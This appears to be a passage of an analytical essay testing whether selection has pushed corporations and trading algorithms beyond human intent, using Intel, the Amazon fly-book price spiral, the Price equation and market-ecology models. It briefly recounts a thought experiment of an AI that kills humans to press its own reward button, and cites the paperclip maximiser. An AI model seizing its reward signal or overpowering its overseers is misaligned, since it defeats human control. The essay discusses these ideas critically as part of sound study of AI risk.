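# Corporations and Trading Algorithms as Products of Selection: Have They Escaped Human Intent?

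## The claim that firms and trading algorithms act beyond anyone's intent

People design corporations and trading algorithms, but some writers on technology and politics describe both as more like organisms, shaped mostly by competition. In their account, firms and trading programs that make money survive, the rest disappear, and the survivors behave in ways that no founder, manager or programmer decided on. Some of these writers go further and call the corporation an early form of artificial intelligence with its own aims. If they are right, several centuries of company history and a few decades of computerised trading are evidence of what happens when people build powerful things they do not fully direct.

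Intel's exit from memory chips in the 1980s is a good example from inside a firm. Intel, a Californian chip maker founded in 1968, made its early fortune from memory, but then Japanese manufacturers began to sell better memory chips for less. Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, reports the management scholar Robert Burgelman's account of what followed. In 1983 and 1984, middle managers gave factory capacity to microprocessors (the chips that run a computer's programs) instead of memory, which in effect took Intel out of its founding business. Two top executives, Andrew Grove and Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, endorsed the move afterwards. In a memoir quoted in Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment*, Grove dates the decision at the top to the middle of 1985, after about a year of argument. Even then, the manager Grove appointed to close the memory business persuaded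 him to pay for more research on a product that both of them knew Intel had no plans to sell.

Intel's managers knowingly chose which chips to make. Together, those decisions changed what kind of company Intel was, and if Burgelman is right, nobody chose that overall change.

The market example is from the spring of 2011, when a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen watched the two prices and worked out the rule behind each. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just low enough to be the cheapest. Some hours later, the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guesses that the second seller did not own the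 book and needed a margin because it would have to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order.

Each rule is sensible alone, but together they multiplied both prices by about 1.268 a day (0.9983 × 1.270589). This is a daily rise of roughly 27%, which doubles a price about every three days and takes a $100 book past $23 million in under two months. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. A day later the cheaper one cost $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. The two rules remain Eisen's inference because neither Amazon nor the sellers answered CNN's questions, according to RealClearMarkets' *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), but the ratios held day after day. By the following Monday the book cost $976.98 and Eisen thought its price was climbing again, which suggests that someone had reset the price and left the rules running.

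### Corporations, order books and selection

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a single person. It can own property, sign contracts, sue, and be sued or prosecuted in its own name, and it continues to exist when the people in it leave or die. A charter, the founding document that a state issues or registers, creates the corporation and sets out its powers. Shareholders put in money in return for shares, which usually carry a vote and a claim on the profits. They elect directors, who oversee the business and can appoint and dismiss its chief executive. Shareholders have limited liability, so if the business fails, they lose only what they paid for their shares. The people who own a large company, oversee it and run it from day to day are often different, which is one reason why it can be hard to determine what the company intended.

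Traders send an electronic stock exchange orders to buy or sell a number of shares, with or without a limit on the price. The exchange's computer keeps unfilled orders in an order book, which lists offers to buy from the highest price down and offers to sell from the lowest price up. Suppose the book shows 200 shares for sale at $10.01, 300 at $10.02 and 500 at $10.05. A trader who orders 600 shares with no price limit buys the first 200, then the 300, then 100 of the last 500. The trader pays about $10.02 a share on average, and the lowest price on offer is now $10.05. If other traders had offered only 100 shares near $10, the same order could have pushed the price up by dollars. Traders call the willingness of others to trade large amounts immediately, near the current price, liquidity. It can disappear quickly because traders can usually cancel their waiting orders.

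A trading algorithm is a program that decides when, what or how to buy and sell, and sends the orders itself. Some split a large order, such as a pension fund's, into small pieces so that it moves the price less. Others trade to make a profit for the firms that run them. High-frequency traders are firms whose algorithms trade very often, hold positions briefly and compete on speed. When many such programs trade on an exchange, each reacts to prices the others have just made, as the booksellers' programs did, but in fractions of a second and with people's savings involved. The crash in US shares on 6 May 2010 made this a public concern.

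Selection means that some variants in a population last or grow more than others because of traits they have. A recession that closes one restaurant in ten at random causes only turnover, but one that closes indebted restaurants more often because of their debt selects against debt. Biologists express this difference with the Price equation, which the next section explains. Selection also varies greatly in strength. Winnowing only removes failures. Cumulative selection runs for many rounds, with newcomers faithfully copying the traits of survivors, so that complicated features no one designed, such as animals' eyes, build up.

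Under these definitions, the two opening cases look less alike. Something like selection occurred inside Intel, because the products that sold well got the factories. The fly book's price rose because two pricing rules each multiplied the other's price, and the product of the two multipliers was greater than one. Selection played no part in this, since no rival rules competed and none were eliminated. Behaviour that nobody chose is therefore not enough to show that selection has occurred, though much loose writing on this subject assumes it is.

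### How the comparison with AI developed

*An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) argued that large corporations meet a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. They hold knowledge in files and in their employees' heads, reason through business procedures, and act by spending, signing and suing. Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued that a tiny company is in effect just its creators, but a big one is a separate agent from even its most powerful member. As evidence, Kuipers noted that Apple could fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

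Kuipers concedes that one can also describe Jobs's removal as politics among Apple's senior managers. This weakens the example more than Kuipers allows. The people who removed Jobs had their own reasons, and the episode shows that a founder can lose a firm to other people in it. Showing that a firm has an aim that none of its members hold would require other evidence. Kuipers appeals to competition, writing that corporations live in "a world of Darwinian selection, which naturally leads to a survival drive", but does not define or measure that selection.

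A year later, Maly's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, published in Quiet Babylon, focused on a mismatch of goals. Maly discussed a thought experiment about an AI that earns a reward whenever a human presses a button to approve its answer. The AI behaves well until it is strong enough to kill the humans and press the button itself. Maly suggested that profit may have long been close to human welfare without being the same thing, and that the difference began to show once firms could reshape the world instead of pleasing customers. Maly called these thoughts hasty and attached "about a million caveats".

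The phrase "slow AI", for companies, spread after a talk that the science fiction writer Charles Stross gave to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. The published text, *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), dates the invention of artificial intelligence to sometime between 1553 and 1844, the year a British statute let people create a company by registering it for a fee. Stross borrowed two ideas from the literature on AI risk. One is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to turn everything within reach into paperclips. The other is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. Companies set out to make cars or beer or insurance, but all of them need revenue, and those that fail to get it go bankrupt or are taken over by a larger rival. Stross did not think firms were pure maximisers, though, because they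 have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge.

Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, published a similar comparison the same month and drew a sharper conclusion from it. Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) described corporations as machines without insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. This argument does not require a firm to have a mind. In Chiang's view, the people in charge are capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. Chiang concluded that technology executives fear a ruthless superintelligent AI because they run ruthless companies. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepted that corporations resemble such an AI but rejected Chiang's conclusion. It pointed out that stars resemble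 fusion power plants in real and important ways, yet nobody infers from this that fusion power plants will never exist. The reply correctly rebuts a bad argument against worrying about AI, but it gives no reason to worry.

The politics professor David Runciman had also made the comparison by 2017, in a conference talk to AI researchers on artificial agency. His book *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) develops it and extends it to the state, which Thomas Hobbes called an "Artificiall Man" in 1651. Runciman argues that states and corporations are superhuman in their capacity to act. They need not be clever, and Hobbes thought a state should function even with a fool at its head. Runciman adds that modern states and corporations can be copied from place to place in a way older institutions could not. He calls their spread the "First Singularity", a transformation of human life that came with longer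 lives and much greater wealth, but also world wars and colonial exploitation. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (DeLong, 2025) also applies the term "slow AI" to markets and bureaucracies.

These writers share a metaphor but apply it differently. Kuipers and Stross treat the individual corporation as the agent. Maly and Chiang mostly blame the market system around it, and Runciman is at least as interested in governments. Kuipers, Stross and Chiang, writing before today's language models existed, doubted that machine intelligence itself was the danger and wanted readers to look at companies instead. Runciman, by contrast, takes machine intelligence seriously and asks what will happen when states and corporations control it.

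### The argument in five steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Assembled from their pieces, it runs like this:

1. Profit decides which firms and which trading strategies last. The next two sections test this, for firms and then for trading strategies.
2. This filtering produces behaviour that nobody chose. Winnowing alone could hardly do so, because it only removes things that people had already tried. Those same two sections ask how faithfully firms and traders pass on what works, and the sections on flash crashes and on trading programs that learn look for the causes of unchosen behaviour in markets.
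3. The resulting entities pursue ends of their own. The section on whose aims a firm pursues takes this up, along with what would count as an escape from human intent.
4. Some of them have taken power from their creators, meaning the founders, investors or chartering state that were supposed to direct them, or an algorithm's owner. The East India Company is the usual example, and the section on corporations that overpowered their creators examines it with others.
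5. So selection, without any designer's intent, can produce dangerous influence. The section on what firms and markets show about AI asks whether this follows, and whether it carries over to AI.

Each step needs its own evidence. Nobody chose the fly book's price, but nothing was pursuing a goal either. A company might seize power from the state that chartered it simply because greedy and capable people ran it. The fourth premise would then be true, but it would not support the fifth, because human intent would fully explain the seizure.

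The same history also supports the more reassuring view that people have long lived with these entities and kept them in check. Some of the best evidence comes from Stross, who notes that turn signals and four-wheel brakes were optional on cars in the 1930s and that seat belts were not standard in the 1950s. Stross credits regulation for the change. Kuipers, too, thought the subjugation of humans by corporations was a real danger but "not inevitable", because humans can rewrite the laws that create corporations. The sections on overpowering corporations and on rules for trading algorithms discuss how well such restraints have worked.

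Stross, however, lists two ways they fail. An industry can capture its regulator, often because the only people who understand the business come from it. The law can also lag behind. Uber had operated for eight years and spread around the world before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross expected the delay to matter more with software that changes faster than legislators and judges can work. If so, a good record of controlling slower-moving companies is only weak evidence that such software can be controlled.

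## Whether selection shapes firms

Profit can shape how firms in general behave only if profitable firms survive or grow more than unprofitable ones and keep doing what made them profitable. If a firm doubles in size but drops the practices that made it grow, its growth does little to spread those practices through the industry. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, adds the effect of differences in survival and growth to the effect of changes within individual members of a population. It applies to any population whose members differ and change, including firms.

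### The Price equation

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

For a population of firms and one routine, meaning a settled way of doing something, the symbols stand for the following:

- $i$ labels a firm.
- $z_i$ is the firm's trait, which is 1 if it has the routine and 0 if it does not. The average, $\bar{z}$, is therefore the routine's share of the population.
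- $w_i$ is the firm's size at the end of a period divided by its size at the start. It is 1.1 for a firm that grows 10% and 0 for one that closes. $\bar{w}$ is the average over all firms.
- $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the firm's own trait, −1 if it loses the routine during the period and +1 if it picks the routine up. $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the routine's share.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive when firms with the routine grow more than firms without it. E is an average over all firms.

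The covariance is the selection term. The average of $w_i\,\Delta z_i$ is the transmission term, which measures firms gaining or losing the routine and gives more weight to those that have grown. If firms start at different sizes, each counts in proportion to its starting size.

Suppose 50 of 100 equal-sized firms have a routine, such as a way of scheduling deliveries, that makes them grow 10% per period, while the other 50 do not grow. The average growth multiple is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.025 (0.55, the average of $w_i z_i$, minus 1.05 × 0.5). If every firm keeps its routine, the transmission term is zero and the routine's share rises by 0.025 ÷ 1.05, from 50% to 52.4%.

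Now suppose that a tenth of the growing firms lose the routine each period, perhaps because the person who ran the schedule left. Five firms, each 1.1 times its old size, go from 1 to 0. This makes the transmission term −0.055, more than twice the size of the selection term, and the routine's share falls to 47.1%.

A 10% loss rate per period eventually wipes the routine out. Each period, growth multiplies the business done under it by 1.1 and loss multiplies it by 0.9, so that business shrinks by 1% while the industry as a whole does not shrink. With a loss rate of 5%, the routine's share would settle at about 45%. Even with no loss, the routine would need about 48 periods to go from half of all business to 99%. How well firms retain what they know therefore matters as much as how much faster the good ones grow.

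### The case for selection

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that firms cannot maximise profit under uncertainty, because each choice leads to a range of possible profits rather than a single figure. The paper proposes looking at firms' results instead of making the usual assumption that they maximise profit. In this account, firms that actually make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. A firm only needs to do better than its actual rivals, which may all be badly run.

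Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If the petrol stations were on another road, different travellers would get through, without any of them having changed course.

Alchian also gives an example closer to business, in which wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that they have not adjusted their workforce in response. Firms that already used few workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. Selection thus lowers the average number of workers per machine, although no employer chose this result. Winnowing alone can produce it, because the firms have to differ and stay as they are but don't have to copy one another.

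Alchian then added imitation to his account. Managers who cannot calculate the best action copy whatever successful firms have in common, which is how customs such as a conventional price markup arise. Some managers copy badly and find something better by accident, and others then copy them. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

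Later economists made a stronger claim. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how Milton Friedman used natural selection in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, which Alchian had given up. Friedman argued that if competition removes firms that fail to maximise profit, economists can treat the survivors as if they do, even when their managers follow habit or guesswork. Stephen Enke had argued in 1951 that this holds at least where many firms compete actively.

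Friedman said little about what a firm passes on from one year to the next. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that firms pass on routines, as organisms pass on genes. In their account, a firm mostly repeats its existing ways of producing, pricing, hiring and investing. It searches for new ones when its results become unsatisfactory, and it expands by investing its profits. Blume and Easley describe a version of the model in which prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. In that version, profit maximisers accumulate earnings fastest and eventually dominate, much as Friedman expected.

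In *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010), Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen later refined the idea of what firms copy. They treat a routine as a stored capacity to act in a certain way, which rests on the habits of the people in the firm. The firm carries routines, and it is the firm that prospers or fails. Hodgson and Knudsen also draw a distinction close to the one between winnowing and cumulative selection.

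### Motives, luck and shifting prices

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, objected to comparing firms to organisms in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She argued that animals compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can feed, and that no similar pressure makes firms compete. People start firms and enter industries to make money, so Alchian could not set motives aside and still explain competition. Penrose added that firms change their environment as well as adapt to it. A company can advertise, lobby for a law, or sometimes buy a rival that is doing better.

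Alchian had never denied that people in business act with a purpose, and the wage example holds whatever their purposes are. But Penrose's objection weakens the larger claim that selection replaces intent. People create new firms and practices to pursue their aims, and those aims partly determine which practices are profitable.

In the 1960s, Winter objected that Friedman's version did not explain how profitable behaviour persists. Suppose a firm happens to choose the most profitable output this year and grows as a result. Its growth makes profit-maximising behaviour more common only if the firm keeps choosing well. If it was just lucky, it will be larger next year but its choice will be ordinary. Friedman needed some lasting feature of firms that links one year's behaviour to the next. Winter proposed routines, but a firm that sticks to its routines will not always maximise profit when conditions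 change.

Luck also makes it hard to tell why some firms survive. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would remain after a thousand years. A century-old company may therefore have survived by luck alone, and inferring otherwise requires knowing how many companies started when it did.

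Selection for survival can also favour different firms from selection for profit, though Friedman's argument treats the two as the same. Blume and Easley report a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms whose profits are partly random. A firm that maximises the expected value of its owners' dividends pays out money once its reserves reach a certain level. Since its reserves never exceed that level, a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that hoards cash serves its owners less well but is more likely to survive.

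Nelson and Winter saw a further difficulty in that the most profitable rule can depend on what other firms are doing. Undercutting everyone may pay well when few firms do it and badly when all of them do. Blume and Easley proved in 2002 that when prices respond to the mix of firms in this way, the process may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. These results are about models and don't show how often this happens, but they do show that a practice isn't necessarily efficient just because the firms that follow it are still in business.

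### Winnowing and design

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the Price equation to argue that corporations barely evolve. He granted that incompetent companies go bankrupt, so the companies we see are more competent than average. Stars are filtered in a similar way. A star that explodes soon after forming is less likely to be in the sky tonight, so the visible stars are disproportionately long-lived. But a long-lived star does not make later stars burn longer, and nobody expects stars to contain complicated parts that seem designed to keep them going.

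Cumulative selection can build complicated parts, but it needs many generations of accurate copying. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and only then can a second gene that depends on it start to spread. DNA can support this because it copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. Companies sometimes spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied into the new company. If a company's descendants no longer resemble it by the fourth generation, selection can accumulate over about four generations at most.

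Yudkowsky argues that people design the complicated features of companies. One can measure the contributions of design and selection in bits, where one bit is enough information to halve a set of possibilities. Specifying a cost accounting system or a global supply chain plan takes hundreds of bits or more, and human designers supply nearly all of them. Bankruptcy adds "a handful of additional bits" by removing some of the designs that failed.

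A reader replied beneath the essay that firms copy good ideas from each other without having offspring, which is Alchian's point about imitation. Consultants carry practices from one client to the next, and a company that takes over another can impose its own methods on the new staff. Franchising comes closest to biological reproduction, since each new restaurant in a chain opens with the same recipes, equipment and training manual, and successful chains open more restaurants.

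Copying of this kind can outweigh differences in growth. In the example of the 100 firms, suppose no firm loses the routine and five of the 50 stagnant firms adopt it. The transmission term becomes +0.05, twice the selection term, and the routine's share rises to 57.1% instead of 52.4%. Yudkowsky's argument about corporate children does not account for this copying.

The reply has limits, though. Another reader answered that American manufacturers had been slow to take up statistical quality control, even though W. Edwards Deming and others promoted it from the 1930s to the mid-1980s. That is one person's account of one practice, but it is a reason not to assume that firms quickly copy whatever works. Even when firms copy faithfully, people still design what is copied. Someone wrote the franchise manual, and the chain's head office can rewrite it. When managers adopt a rival's practice because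 they understand why it works, they are selecting it by their own judgement, and the practice is no less intended.

Imitation more plausibly escapes human intent when the imitators do not understand what they are copying. A manager may copy a successful company's open-plan offices along with its inventory system, without knowing which helped. If this happens often enough, an industry could end up with customs that nobody decided on or can justify. Such copying would also be a poor way to accumulate profitable traits, because useless practices would spread along with useful ones.

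### How strongly markets select

Economists have tested the selection argument by asking where improvements in productivity come from. Labour productivity is the value a firm adds to its materials divided by the number of people it employs. In an industry of two firms with equal workforces, one producing 100 per worker and the other 60, the average is 80. That average rises to 84 if the more productive firm's share of the workers goes from 50% to 60%. It also rises to 84 if no workers move and each firm's productivity rises by 4. The first change happens between firms and corresponds to the selection term of the Price equation, while the second happens inside firms and corresponds to the transmission term.

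In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues divided productivity growth in this way for 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees, from 2000 to 2007 (from 2001 in Germany). They then tested how much of the variation in firms' sales growth could be explained by productivity. The percentages below are medians across industries.

| Country | Firms | Productivity growth due to workers shifting between firms | Variation in sales growth that productivity accounts for |
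|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

Nearly all the improvement happened inside firms. The German figure is negative because, in the typical industry, workers shifted slightly towards less productive firms. Productivity varied widely between firms, which gave selection plenty to act on. A British firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. Selection was also no stronger in the United States and Britain, whose markets are reputed to be more competitive. These figures are for the typical industry, and individual industries differed greatly, with no obvious pattern. In French textiles, for instance, movement between firms accounted for 57% of productivity growth, but its contribution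 was negative in textiles in the other three countries.

Sales growth gives somewhat more support for selection, but almost all of the effect came from changes in a firm's productivity. The level of productivity explained close to nothing, so firms that had been far more productive than their rivals for years did not reliably outgrow them. Sales did tend to rise in the year a firm's productivity jumped, but some of that may not be selection, because a sudden rise in demand increases both a firm's sales and the value it adds per worker. Dosi and colleagues expect any bias in their estimates to exaggerate the effect of productivity.

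In theory, more productive firms earn higher profits, and more profitable firms grow faster. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) tested both relationships on French firms from 1989 to 2004 and Italian firms from 1991 to 2004, again with at least 20 employees. More productive firms were clearly more profitable, but profitability accounted for only about 5% of the variation in growth in most industries. Because firms might need time to turn profits into growth, Bottazzi and colleagues also compared averages over periods of about four or five years. With these averages, the relation between productivity and growth was too weak to distinguish from zero in about half of the industries.

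This fits poorly with the model in which profitable firms invest their earnings and take over the market. Owners may withdraw the earnings, or managers may prefer to keep the firm at a comfortable size. But the evidence does not show that profit is irrelevant to survival, because both studies mainly follow firms that stay in business. Dosi and colleagues could not tell a firm that had closed from one that was missing from the data. They cite earlier international evidence that about half of new firms die within five years, and they found competition harsher among small and medium-sized firms than among large ones. Selection may well act mostly on young firms, which these studies cover poorly or not at all.

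Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied survival in industries with separate data on each producer's prices and quantities. Most studies measure output in money, so a concrete plant that pours more concrete per worker than its neighbour can look no more productive if it charges less. Technical efficiency and strong demand both help a producer survive, but efficient producers tend to charge low prices, while producers in strong demand tend to charge high ones. Earlier studies mixed the two effects and so understated how much each matters.

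Selection on survival is therefore stronger than the money-based studies implied, and it favours profitability. A plant can be profitable because it is efficient, its customers are loyal, or its nearest rival is 50 miles away. The correction does less to strengthen the link with growth, since Bottazzi and colleagues tested profitability itself and found that it barely predicted which firms would expand.

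### How companies die

Failure accounts for a minority of deaths among listed companies, though one would expect it to account for most of them if unprofitable companies regularly failed and profitable ones lived on. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 companies whose shares traded in North America between 1950 and 2009, and counts a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1% of the deaths, bankruptcy 4.5% and liquidation 3.5%. Most of the rest left the stock market or disappeared for reasons the database classes as "other".

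An acquisition can rescue a failing company or reward the founders of a thriving one. The acquired company often continues in some form inside its buyer, as Daepp and colleagues point out, so its routines may survive too. Counting acquisitions as company deaths therefore overstates how much behaviour the market removes. Acquisitions can also spread behaviour, if the buyer replaces the acquired company's methods with its own.

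Half of a group of newly listed companies had disappeared after about ten years (estimates range from 7 to 12 years, depending on the method), and the risk of disappearing was about the same at every age. If some companies had lasting traits that protected them, the fragile companies would tend to disappear first, and the risk would fall as the group aged. A roughly constant risk is consistent with companies disappearing at random, and it suggests either that such traits are rare or that they stop working as markets change.

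The lottery is only an approximation. Companies that were larger when they entered the data lasted longer, and a few seem to survive for much longer than a constant risk would allow. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578, went into liquidation only in 2006. Listed companies have also passed the stage at which most young firms fail. But they include most of the giant corporations in the comparison with AI, and it is fairly unusual for these to die from losing money.

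### What selection can and cannot explain

Yudkowsky's "handful" of bits is about right. Picking out the single fittest company among the 26,561 in Daepp and colleagues' survival analysis would take fewer than 15 bits, because halving that number 15 times leaves less than one company. This is the most that one round of selection could contribute, and it assumes that luck plays no part. More rounds could add more bits, but only if new companies faithfully copied the winners each time. Selection between firms cannot have produced a large corporation's accounting rules, product designs or management structure, which people created.

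Not all of that was planned from the top, because selection also happens inside firms. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) writes the Price equation for organisations with one term for selection between groups, which can be firms or departments, and another for selection within groups. The framework is theoretical and doesn't estimate how strong each kind of selection is, but it fits the contest between products for Intel's factories. Some of the improvement that Dosi and colleagues attribute to learning inside firms may also have come from selection inside them. But Intel's managers set the rule that decided which product won, and they could change it. Harré similarly notes that routines, unlike genes, operate within governance structures that people designed.

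Selection between firms can make simple traits more or less common. A few bits of selection are enough to favour firms with large cash reserves, low wage bills or a location far from competitors. The trait has to exist already, and it must affect profit or survival strongly enough to make a difference despite luck. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay observed that a single step of selection can have dramatic results without building anything complicated, if a rare type that spreads quickly is already present. Among firms, the equivalent would be a few companies willing to do something harmful and profitable that the others refuse to do.

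Suppose companies with 1% of an industry's business ignore a costly safety rule and grow 10% a year while the others don't grow. If they keep ignoring the rule and nobody copies them, they will have half of the industry after about 48 years. The weak link between profit and growth in the French and Italian data suggests that it would usually take longer. Imitation could cut the time to a few years, but the practice would then be spreading because managers saw it benefit their competitors and decided to adopt it.

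## Whether profit selects among trading strategies

Selection among firms is weak partly because firms copy success badly and partly because profitable firms often fail to grow. Both problems should be smaller for trading algorithms, since a copy of a program behaves exactly like the original and its owner can double the money behind it in an afternoon. Trading algorithms are therefore where we should most expect profit to shape behaviour.

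Copying a trading program's code exactly does not guarantee that it stays profitable, because its profitability also depends on what everyone else in the market is doing. In the terms of the Price equation, a program can lose the trait that made it grow even when its instructions are copied perfectly.

### Strategies as species

Farmer (2002), in *Market force, ecology and evolution*, described this dependence mathematically. Doyne Farmer, a physicist, worked on the paper while on leave from Prediction Company, a firm whose computers made trading decisions without human intervention. In Farmer's scheme a trading strategy is like a species, and the capital invested in it is like the species' population. Inventing a strategy corresponds to mutation. Reinvested profit and money from outside investors take the place of reproduction:

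$$\Delta c = a\,g + \gamma$$

Here $c$ is the strategy's capital, $\Delta c$ is its change over one period, and $g$ is the previous period's profit. The reinvestment rate, $a$, is the capital added per dollar of profit. It can be greater than 1 because good results attract outside investors. The last term, $\gamma$, is money that comes in for reasons unrelated to profit. A $100 million fund that earns $10 million grows to $105 million if its owners withdraw half the profit ($a$ = 0.5). It grows to $120 million if they withdraw nothing and outsiders add another $10 million ($a$ = 2).

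Some people trade for reasons other than profit, such as savers who sell shares to pay for retirement. Farmer compares their strategies to plants, which bring energy into an ecosystem, and speculators to the animals that live off that energy. Without money from these traders or from dividends, the speculators in the model would eventually run out of money to win.

A trading strategy's own effect on prices limits its capital, much as food limits the size of an animal population. Suppose a share reliably rises 1% overnight, and each $1 million that traders put into exploiting this reduces their return by 0.1 percentage points, because their trades move the price against them. A lone trader does best by putting in $5 million, which earns 0.5%, or $25,000. A trader who keeps reinvesting until $10 million is in the trade earns nothing. If nine traders find the pattern and each tries to maximise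 its own profit, they put in $1 million each and earn $9,000 between them. In Farmer's model, one profit-maximising trader removes half of a pattern, and it takes a large number of such traders to make it disappear.

Selection among trading strategies therefore tends to limit itself. A strategy usually loses its advantage as it spreads, so capital should move towards a mixture in which every surviving strategy earns about the same. The imaginary companies that ignored a safety rule, by contrast, kept the same growth advantage until they had half of their industry.

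### A market with three strategies

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2021), in *How market ecology explains market malfunction*, tested how well capital reaches that mixture in a simulated market with one bond, one share and three strategies. Value investors estimate the share's worth from its dividends, then buy when the price is below that estimate and sell when it is above. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Noise traders represent non-professionals who trade mostly to save money or raise cash, and their orders are largely random.

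Scholl and colleagues first held each strategy's wealth fixed and tried many different splits. Across most of the range, each strategy did best when it had little of the market's wealth. All three earned the same return, 2.05% a year, when noise traders had about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. Simply holding the share returned 2%. Crowding affected trend followers most. Near the balance point, their returns fell more than twenty times as fast as noise traders' when each group's share of wealth grew.

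The strategies also helped or harmed one another, depending on how wealth was divided among them. At the balance point, extra money in any one strategy raised the returns of the other two, because it distorted prices in a way they could exploit. When value investors had more than half of the wealth, trend followers profited at their expense.

Scholl and colleagues then let profits and losses accumulate. On average, the market moved from most starting splits towards the balance point, but individual runs differed greatly from the average. After 200 simulated years, the split was often more than 20% away from balance, and some large shifts in wealth took over a century. Moving capital faster does not produce strong selection if the profits it follows are mostly luck. When Scholl and colleagues varied the reinvestment rate from 0.1 to 3, the market approached its long-run pattern at about the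 same pace, but changing how erratically the noise traders behaved had a substantial effect.

The shifts in wealth also affected prices. In one 200-year run, the three strategies' wealth accounted for 79% of the variation in the share's volatility (how much its price fluctuates) and 33% of the variation in its mispricing (the gap between its price and what its dividends are worth). The price was most volatile when value investors had suddenly lost a lot of money while trend followers still had plenty. Value investors steady the price by buying when it is too low, while trend followers push it further in the direction it is already moving.

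None of the simulated traders intended this turbulence, and it required no new strategy. But the strategies coexist partly because Scholl and colleagues chose the model's settings so that each strategy would be profitable at some split of wealth. Few studies have checked the theory against real markets, since this requires records of who traded with whom. In a 2021 talk at the Bank of Canada, *How market ecology, leverage and network dynamics explain market malfunction*, Farmer still called market ecology a hypothesis and noted that regulators had the data to test it.

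### Skill, luck and time

A simple calculation shows why selection in the simulated market was so slow. Suppose two strategies start with equal capital and reinvest everything, one growing 8% a year and the other 5%. Without luck, the better strategy would hold 57% of their combined capital after ten years. If each strategy's annual return also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between their returns averages 3 points a year with a standard deviation of about 21 (15 × √2). Over ten years, the better strategy gains about 30 points from its higher average return, while luck typically moves the gap by 67 points in either direction. The worse strategy therefore has about a one-in-three chance of being ahead after ten years.

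The Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of trading performance, divides a strategy's average return by the standard deviation of its returns. For the gap between the two strategies here, the ratio is 3 ÷ 21, or about 0.14 a year. The expected gain from an edge grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of time, so an edge with an annual Sharpe ratio of $S$ is $S\sqrt{t}$ standard deviations after $t$ years. It therefore takes $(2/S)^2$ years to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

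| Sharpe ratio of the edge | Example | Time to reach two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A strategy slightly better than holding US shares | 400 years |
| 0.14 | 8% against 5% growth, as above | 200 years |
| 1 | A good strategy against random trading | 4 years |
| 5 | A high-frequency strategy against a slower rival | About 2 months |

High-frequency strategies can have such large ratios because they make many small trades, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. Selection can therefore be a thousand times faster in one part of the market than in another. Where people hold shares for years, the market usually changes before anyone can tell which strategy was better.

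The calculation also assumes that investors compare only two strategies. When they compare many, some worthless ones will look good by chance, which Farmer calls the "millionth monkey" problem. If 20 traders have no skill, there is a 37% chance that at least one will have a record two standard deviations above zero after four years. With 100 such traders, the chance is 90%. An investor who sees only the best of these records and gives that trader more money is rewarding someone who was only lucky.

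Even a good strategy takes time to accumulate capital. Farmer notes that a fund earning 25% a year needs about 30 years to turn $1 million into $1 billion from its own profits. If outside investors help it double every year, it needs ten. Farmer estimates from growth rates and the difficulty of detecting skill that markets take years to decades to eliminate a profitable pattern.

### Whether markets favour traders who are right

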